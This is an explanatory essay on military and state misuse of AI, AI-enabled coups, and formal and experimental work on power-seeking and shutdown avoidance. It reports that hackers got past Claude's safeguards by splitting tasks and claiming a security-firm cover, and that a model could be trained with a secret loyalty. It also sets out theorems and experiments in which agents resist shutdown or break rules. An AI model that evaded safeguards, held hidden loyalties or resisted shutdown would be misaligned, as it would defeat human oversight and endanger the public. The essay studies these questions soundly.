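In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham based the report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. If Lavender marked 37,000 people and a tenth of the identifications were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

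The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the system exists and that people made the final decisions, but they disagree about whether those people exercised real judgment, which outsiders can't easily check.

In the second case, early in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American forces mistakenly struck an all-girls school that their data labelled as a military facility. According to NOTUS, the data were reportedly out of date, and Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

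That is one attack every 86 seconds, but people could have had longer than that to consider each target, because many people can check different targets at once. The report also doesn't establish that an AI system selected the school, and a human planner with the same old data could have made the same mistake. AI could still be indirectly to blame, because a faster process produces more targets and leaves less time to notice that a label is wrong.

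Anthropic reported the third case in November 2025. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few. By its account, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few decisions. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards by dividing the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm. Anthropic also said Claude sometimes invented login details or exaggerated its findings, so the hackers still had to check its work. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

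No AI system in these cases pursued a goal of its own against its users. The hackers came closest to the kind of misuse people usually have in mind, and they succeeded partly because the model treated what they told it as true.

### When soldiers are no longer needed

Armed forces can also turn on their own country. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the government. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained the president and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

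Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group, or even one person, could seize power without persuading many others to help.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying an unlawful order. If they decide independently and one refusal is enough to stop the coup, its chance of success is

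0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If obedient AI systems replace 15 of the commanders, the chance that nobody refuses rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they replace all 20, nobody is left to refuse. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others, or a show of confidence may persuade everyone to obey. But the example shows why AI could make refusal less likely long before it has replaced the whole army.

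Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from the institute where Davidson works, lists three ways in which AI would raise the risk:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. A head of state might do this openly, by putting systems that follow only the president's orders into the army and civil service.
- Somebody could build in a secret loyalty. An engineer or executive at an AI company might train a model to serve them in a crisis, and the model would behave normally until then. If the army later bought it, the army would also acquire the hidden loyalty.
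- A few people could have exclusive access to the best systems for designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. They could use these to gain power gradually and attempt a coup only when they were strong enough.

On this view, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. Established democracies are also in danger, because their safeguards too depend on people who can refuse to take part.

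This is a forecast about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. Today's models can't run a country, and replacing soldiers would also take large numbers of capable robots. The slow institutional adoption that Kapoor and colleagues describe would be another obstacle, since an army has to adopt the systems before anyone can use them in a coup. But the plotters include the people who decide what institutions adopt, and they could have respectable reasons for buying the systems, such as saving money or protecting soldiers' lives.

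### Why obedience makes matters worse

The officer who blacked out the hospitals gave the order to a machine. A technician might have refused, pretended the switch was broken or telephoned a newspaper, but a perfectly obedient system would do none of these. Such a system would be the ideal solution to the winter blackout, provided that the engineers remembered to forbid cutting off the hospitals, but its obedience would also make it the worst system to put under the officer's command.

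This is why the philosopher Yum warns that alignment work could make the world less safe. How serious the problem is depends on who uses the AI. It is far more serious for an army than for a translation service, where it hardly matters.

One response is to build systems that refuse clearly unlawful orders, as soldiers have a duty to do. Somebody would then have to decide which orders count as unlawful and what the system should do when it can't tell. Commanders also don't fully control a system that overrules them, which is what people worried about loss of control want to avoid. A system that declined to act but accepted correction and shutdown would be less worrying than one that tried to stop its commanders.

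Davidson and colleagues also want safeguards that don't depend on the system's judgement. They want AI companies to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They argue that governments should set principles for their own use of AI and oversee the leading projects more closely. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a secret loyalty in one model would give whoever planted it control over only part of the army.

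### What counts as misuse

Misuse is harm that somebody intends, but people disagree about which harms are legitimate. A government that attacks another country usually says it is defending itself, while the country it attacks calls this aggression, so the same use of targeting software can be described as lawful defence or as a crime. Spying raises the same problem. The group that used Claude broke into other countries' computers, but if it worked for the Chinese state, its government presumably regarded this as legitimate intelligence work, which most powerful states also do.

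Mistakes raise a different difficulty. The strike on the Iranian school was a terrible error, and nobody has shown that the people who ordered it meant to hit a school. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The causes it lists include jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Civilian harm also counts as unintended if it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intentions allow.

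Describing every wrongful death as misuse would hide whether the cause was a mistake or a deliberate choice. Better data might have saved the school from a mistaken attack, but would only help an officer who wanted to attack it.

Many real cases fall between these two. If commanders know that a tenth of the names on a list are wrong and approve strikes after 20 seconds, they don't intend to kill any particular innocent person, but they know they will kill some. That is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake. People who think human users are the main danger can reasonably cite such cases as support, since commanders choose how much error to accept.

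### The law of armed conflict and human judgement

The law of armed conflict already has rules that cover attacks with any weapon, including attacks that use AI. They require armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take feasible precautions, including checking what a target is. They also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

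Applying them is harder, because if an officer approves a target that an approved system recommended, the officer, the commander and the developer can each blame someone else. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes the existing norms as contested and incomplete. It explores remedies that include design limits, oversight throughout a system's life and "meaningful human control".

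US policy uses different words. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires evidence that a weapon works reliably in realistic conditions, and clear procedures for operators to switch its functions on and off.

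The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, because "appropriate" could mean a decision about every target or a single decision to release a drone over a battlefield. It also contains little about language models that help staff draw up target lists, since such a model is not itself a weapon.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. Under the order, AI systems should respect the chain of command and be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These requirements are sensible protections against error and loss of control, but they would not stop an unlawful order from the top of the chain. The memorandum relies on existing law, civil liberties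 and commanders' responsibility for upholding both to prevent that. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

A defence official told NOTUS that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, isn't very worried about the update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put the central role of human judgement into law. A Senate bill would ban the military from letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, and from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but it doesn't specify what that judgement would involve.

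Rules for military AI only help if people follow them. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that some Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects the watchdog surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

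### The UN talks

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

Before a conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on legal rules for AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the wording was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last morning, the text proposed only to "negotiate" an "instrument", though one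 that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate", "instrument" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

The countries therefore have two more years to develop something that may or may not be binding. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text, and ABC News reports that other activists do too. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

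Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. This would avoid the veto, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. The United States and Russia, which are among the main developers of AI weapons, joined neither of the earlier treaties.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

No treaty governs military AI, and US rules are loose. Some of the firmest limits have come from Anthropic, a company that sells it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025, then sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*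 (2026).

The department was asking only for lawful uses, so the dispute was about what the law allows or might allow. Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a concern about error that could disappear as the technology improves. It opposed mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which a more reliable system would make worse.

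The talks failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The company sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that stopped military contractors from doing any business with it (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The Pentagon could still choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

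On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic disagreed and was considering an appeal to the full court.

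The government has a serious argument for limiting AI companies' control over military systems. A company that could switch off an army's AI in wartime would have enormous power, and voters can't remove its head as they can a president. Davidson and colleagues name the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters of a coup. The White House memorandum addresses this by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict a system the armed forces depend on. But this requirement also removes a check on the government, because a company that can't withhold its system can't refuse to take part in an abuse.

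Developers' limits are a fragile protection. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, a point the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) stressed to its clients. If one developer refuses, the department can turn to a competitor. Limits would hold better if every leading developer adopted them or if Congress put them into law.

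### Does superintelligence distract from these harms?

Some critics say that talk of uncontrolled superintelligence distracts from what people are doing with AI now. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the institute had dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored actual harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They also objected to writing about AI as if it acted by itself, arguing that responsibility belongs to the people who build it.

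Their point about responsibility applies especially to weapons, though their reply wasn't about weapons. If a newspaper reports that "an AI" bombed a school, readers may forget to ask who supplied the data and who approved the target. Critics can also point to the European Union's AI Act, which regulates many civilian uses of AI but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence about the public, whose concern about one kind of risk doesn't seem to reduce their concern about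 the other. It is weaker evidence about ministers and officials, whose time is limited.

Many people work on both problems. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and its founder, Max Tegmark, condemned the outcome in Geneva. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI before helping write the report on coups.

The history of the Geneva talks suggests that distraction is not the main reason the rules are weak. Tegmark complained that governments had spent 14 years just talking about these weapons, so the talks began long before superintelligence became a popular subject. They have stalled because powerful countries want the weapons and can veto a treaty, and both would still be true if people talked less about superintelligence.

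## What do the mathematical results about random goals prove?

An AI system's goals matter less if the main danger is the people who use it. But Bostrom's argument depends on predicting what a machine would do when nobody knows its final goal. Several researchers have looked for a way to do this by working out how agents with random goals would behave.

Suppose a machine reaches one outcome if it is switched off and can choose between three others if it stays on. We don't know its goal, so we draw the value of each outcome under that goal independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest value, and three of them require staying on, so the probability that staying on serves the goal best is 3/4. If staying on allows *n* outcomes, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% for 99 outcomes.

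In this calculation, the preference for staying on comes entirely from the larger number of outcomes that staying on allows, not from a survival instinct. The calculation predicts something about a real machine only if one against three is the right way to divide up the outcomes and we can treat the machine's values as random.

### States, rewards and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a general theory from this idea. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model for agents that learn from rewards. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action, and the next state depends on that action and possibly on chance. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects each time it is in that state.

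The agent gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted total reward. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

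They define the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest discounted total reward the agent can earn from *s* under reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

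Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A machine in the off state stays there and collects the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the off state has a power of 1/2. A machine that can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward collects 2/3 per step on average. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

### What "most" reward functions means

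These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If we knew that the agent got a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for anything else, the off state would have the most power. To get a result that didn't depend on such a choice, Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An option is favoured by "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function they start with, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

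In the opening example, suppose the machine's values for the four outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Being off gets the 3 in six of the 24 possible orders, so staying on is best in the other 18, again three-quarters. This count doesn't show that the orders are equally likely in practice, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others.

The main results are two theorems, one about states and one about actions. According to the first, if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the state with more futures has at least as much power for most reward functions. According to the second, an agent choosing between two regions that it can't otherwise reach tends to do best by entering the larger one, provided it contains a copy of the smaller.

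Exact copies are rare in realistic settings, so Turner and colleagues prove a broader result for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends not to end up in any given state for ever. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck at "game over", while one who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, though few resemble the game's actual score.

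The same result implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever at one particular spot in a room. The off state is special in this model only because it is a single state that the robot cannot leave.

The action that leads to more power is not always the one most likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small world in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal with probability 2/3. The second action can come out best more often and still lead to less power because power depends on how well the agent does on average.

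All these results concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also conjecture, without proof, that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), models a world divided into regions, where an agent can move resources between regions to generate more. An agent that cares about only one region still has a use for resources in the others, unless taking them uses up more than it gains. This is a simple version of Bostrom's point that people's bodies contain matter a machine could use. Tarsney objects that the model relies on particular rules for how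 regions change and resources grow, so it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

In a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli accept that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal" and that the real world is not fully observable. They replace the assumption of optimal policies with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as which state carries the reward, can easily change what it chooses.

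If each setting that makes an agent accept shutdown has three rearrangements that make it stay on, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least three-quarters of the settings make the agent stay on. This reasoning applies to many imperfect ways of making decisions, but the result is still only a count of settings and doesn't show which ones developers will end up with. Turner also argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a trained agent may not learn to pursue its training reward at all.

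*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adds training to the model. It assumes that the agent learns some goal that fits its training, meaning a goal for which its behaviour in training was the best possible. In the game where the coin always lay in the same place, both "get the coin" and "go to that spot" fit the training.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't reach any state it saw in training. The rewards of these new states made no difference during training, so swapping them produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If a goal favours shutdown, they swap the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can visit again and again. If the agent is patient enough, it now prefers to carry on. With *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown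 corresponds to *n* goals that don't, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Shutdown also brings less reward in this model than in Turner's original one, because the agent collects the reward for being off only once rather than at every step. At γ = 0.9, an agent that can return to a state every second step collects a discounted total of about 5.3 times that state's reward, so being off has to be more than five times as rewarding to compete.

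Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal and that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a high value of γ and a sharp break between training and the new situation. Most criticism concerns the assumption that the goals are equally likely.

### Replacing the off state with a dream world

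Thorstad criticises the division into outcomes by replacing the single off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states, where it only does something like counting sheep, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside. Turner and colleagues' own theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

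With three outcomes outside Dreamland and nine inside it, there is a 9/12, or 75%, chance that the best of the twelve is in Dreamland. Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. They can accept that developers could make AI agents safe by teaching them about Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them similarly.

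Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but it undermines the original count. If the nine dream states always have the same value, they count as one outcome, and the probability of going in falls to 25%. The world is the same in both calculations, and the probability changes because we have changed our assumption about which differences the agent cares about.

A defender could say that the outcomes outside differ in ways that matter for many goals. A world full of paperclips is very different from one full of computers calculating pi, while the difference between one dream of sheep and another would matter for hardly any goal. This is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents value, and the theorem was meant to avoid such assumptions.

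Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which could include saving whales. Their theorems may help explain why a dangerous agent would be hard to switch off, but they don't show that an agent is likely to be dangerous.

### Which goals does training produce?

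The other weak point is the assumption that goals are random. Thorstad imagines a man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. The man values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways of reassigning the values, one of the crimes has the highest value. But the man's values came from his upbringing, not from a random draw among the 24, so this doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out decent. Adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous.

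Thorstad makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar's model. Suppose an AI agent has learned not to steal garden snakes and comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. If every goal that fits its training were equally likely, it would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to leave it. But AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and these carry over to new cases. Thorstad allows that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, which would be a real problem, but the theorem doesn't show that this happens.

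Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked such reasoning more broadly in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main target was the argument that AI systems will probably pretend to share their developers' goals, because many more possible goals would lead a system to pretend than would match the developers' own. They replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything useful.

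Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs on a set of labelled pictures, and we show it 20 new ones. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to label the new pictures, all consistent with the labels it has already seen. Only one is entirely correct, and the average one gets ten pictures right. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance. Trained networks usually do much better, so training must strongly favour some labellings over others.

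Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of the network's internal numbers, or the programs those settings could represent, instead of the possible labellings. Many more settings produce a simple rule than produce any particular random labelling, so this count correctly predicts that networks learn. It could still predict a dangerous goal if that goal were simple enough.

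Hubinger's reply justifies counting as a method, but not Krakovna and Kramar's number, because they give equal weight to every goal that fits the training. It also doesn't show that dangerous goals are simple. Both sides need to know which goals training favours, and finding out will mostly take experiments.

### Gallow's model: two options come out even

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, but reaches much weaker conclusions than Bostrom. He gives each complete way the world might turn out an independent random value, which is as likely to be a given amount above the shared average as below it.

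If the agent has only two acts to choose from, each is equally likely to be the better one. Any set of desires that favours act A has a mirror image, in which every value above the average becomes one equally far below it, and vice versa. The mirror image is just as likely, and it favours act B by the same amount.

This differs from the opening calculation, where staying on was the better choice three times in four, because the machine there could choose again after staying on. If staying on led at random to one of the three outcomes, the machine would compare the value of being off with the average of the three other values. In Gallow's model it would then prefer each option half the time.

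Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions. One favours acts that leave less to chance, if the random values follow a bell curve and there are at least three acts. The expected utility of an act with many possible results is an average of many values, so it tends to fall near the middle, while an act with a certain result is more often the best or the worst. In his example, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He doubts that this bias favours technology or self-improvement, because their results are hard to predict.

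An agent with random desires is also biased towards keeping them. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them, in which case it will certainly choose *a*. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires. If the values it assigns to the outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires leads to the best outcome two times in three. This supports Bostrom's inclusion of goal preservation in his list of instrumental goals.

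Finally, the agent tends to prefer acts that could give it more choices later. Gallow imagines a game that offers one prize a day and ends when the agent takes one. If there are ten prizes and the agent knows what they all are, the first is the best one time in ten, so the agent waits nine times in ten. The opening calculation is an example of this bias.

An agent can prefer choices that could lead to more choices without preferring to survive. In another of Gallow's games, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent that makes a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play roulette, because most of the possible plans begin that way. Killing everyone might not give an agent more choices, since other people and their plans create many of the decisions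 it has to make.

Gallow also proves a lower bound. When an agent has *n* acts to choose from, and may care which act it performs as well as what follows, the probability that it chooses any particular one is at least

1/2ⁿ⁻¹

To be the best choice, an act has to beat each of the *n* − 1 others, and it has an even chance against any one of them. Beating some of them can only make it likelier to beat the rest, so the probability that it beats them all is at least the product of the even chances, (1/2)^(*n* − 1). Every act therefore has some chance of being best, but this lower bound falls quickly, from 25% for three acts to 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten.

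Even where a bias makes one outcome more likely than another, both can still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Gallow's model may be too random to represent what Bostrom had in mind. If every possible world gets an independent value, knowing the value of a world with a million paperclips doesn't help us predict the value of an otherwise identical world with a million and one. An agent that wants paperclips or digits of pi has much more structured values, and more resources usually let it get more of what it wants. Someone could therefore accept all of Gallow's proofs and still think that agents with goals of this kind would commonly gather resources, but they would have to argue that AI systems will have such goals.

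*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by deriving its result from premises about an agent's persistence instead of a distribution over goals. It treats the possibility of human override as bad for the agent, whatever the agent wants. But that possibility might not be bad for an agent that wants people to be able to overrule it.

### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how goals are distributed, and his results are more favourable to Bostrom. His distribution must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any set of values, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. The values don't have to be independent. He measures an agent's power by the set of "lotteries" it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability for each final outcome. He then compares two positions in four ways:

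- Inclusion: the stronger position offers every lottery the weaker one does, and at least one more. A random agent is more likely to choose it than the weaker one.
- Interiority: the stronger position extends the weaker one's options in every direction, as extra money might if it improved the chances of any project. A random agent chooses it with probability 1.
- Permuted inclusion: the stronger position includes the weaker one's lotteries after a relabelling of the outcomes. A random agent is at least as likely to choose it.
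- Permuted interiority: after a relabelling, the stronger position extends the weaker one's options in every direction. A random agent is more likely to choose it, but not certain to.

Survival fits the definition of inclusion quite well. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it has only one lottery available. A surviving agent can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others too. On Tarsney's account, then, the survivor gives up nothing, whereas in the opening example staying on meant giving up the outcome of being off.

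This is an idealisation, as Tarsney says. An agent that fights off its operators and then does nothing produces a different world from one that lets them switch it off. An agent that cares about obeying its operators may value the two worlds very differently.

Tarsney also shows that not every pair of positions can be ranked by power in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

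| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that objects to only one outcome wants protection against it, while an agent that is satisfied by only one outcome wants help reaching it. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

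The problem mostly disappears if an agent could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would want that power, since it would give each a value close to 1, and they might accept a considerable risk to get it. If the hard-to-please agent expects 1/2 without such power, nearly 1 with it and 0 if the attempt fails, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 50%. An agent that already expects 5/6 would need a chance above about 83%. This is why Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict less about agents that keep one another in check.

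Gaining power in this sense needn't take any away from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would defer to anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, an agent that seeks power will tend to disempower others to some extent. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and leaves open whether they will be hard to align.

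### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem doesn't use random goals. It concerns a single agent that can prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. The agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen once the button is pressed. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have no preference about when they stop.

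The proof uses some standard conditions on rational preference and assumes that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from later choices. It also assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad objects that an agent that respects people's wishes would care a great deal about tampering after they had asked it to shut down. He adds that their request would be evidence that carrying on was dangerous. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone but drops it when told to. Thornley argues that training an agent to dislike tampering would be hard, but the theorem doesn't show how hard.

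Such agents may also be less useful than ordinary ones. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in a simple grid game while having no preference about when they stop. In his example, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, giving the agent time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press it, while one of Cullen's agents presses it only some of the time and so collects fewer coins on average.

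### The results compared

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The world consists of regions, and resources follow fixed rules | Agents often gain by taking resources from regions they don't care about | The conclusion depends on the rules for regions and resources |
| Turner and colleagues | Optimal policies in a finite, fully observable world | Most reward functions favour keeping options open and, for very patient agents, avoiding shutdown | "Most" is a count of reassigned rewards, which depends on how the model divides up the states |
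| Turner and Tadepalli | A change of settings can easily redirect the agent's choices | Agents needn't be optimal for most settings to favour power | The settings that developers end up with may not be typical |
| Krakovna and Kramar | All goals that fit the training are equally likely, and the new situation is unlike training | At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of those goals favour avoiding shutdown | Training favours some goals over others, and lessons carry over to new situations |
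| Gallow | Each possible world has an independent random value | Two acts come out even, with biases towards certainty, keeping desires and later choices | Real goals have more structure, and a bias may be small |
| Tarsney | The agent maximises expected utility, and the distribution of goals favours no outcome | Agents tend to choose larger sets of options, especially near-absolute power | Power can't rank every pair of positions, and real goals may not be random |
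| Thornley | Standard conditions on preference, and indifference to tampering with the button | An agent that prefers one result of the button to the other will try to bring it about | An agent that respects shutdown requests may not be indifferent to tampering |

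## What do present AI systems do?

The theorems don't show which goals training produces, so researchers have to study trained systems to find out. Since 2025, several teams have given AI agents tasks in which breaking a rule, avoiding shutdown or taking extra resources would help, and have counted how often the agents did so. The rates range from 0% to 95%, largely because the teams counted different things.

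### What would count as evidence

Suppose researchers test the grid system from the winter blackout with a rule against disconnecting the hospitals, and it disconnects them anyway. Bostrom's argument predicts this, because cutting off the hospitals helps the system supply the factory, but there are other possible explanations. The system might have interpreted the order to supply the factory as overriding the rule. It might have treated the test as a story and played a ruthless machine, or repeated a pattern from its training text, which describes many machines that turn on people. It might also have opened the wrong breaker.

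A good way to separate these explanations is to vary only whether the act is useful. If the system still cuts off the hospitals when the factory has its own generator, usefulness isn't the reason. If it cuts them off only when the factory would otherwise stop, it probably does so because this keeps the factory running.

Researchers also have to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. An agent that copies itself on request has shown an ability, but Bostrom's prediction is about what agents do without being asked. Even a clear result on one task would not establish his thesis, which covers a wide range of final goals. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) acknowledge that their experiment can provide evidence that agents broke a rule because doing so helped with a task, but not that agents with other goals would do the same.

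### The blackmail experiment

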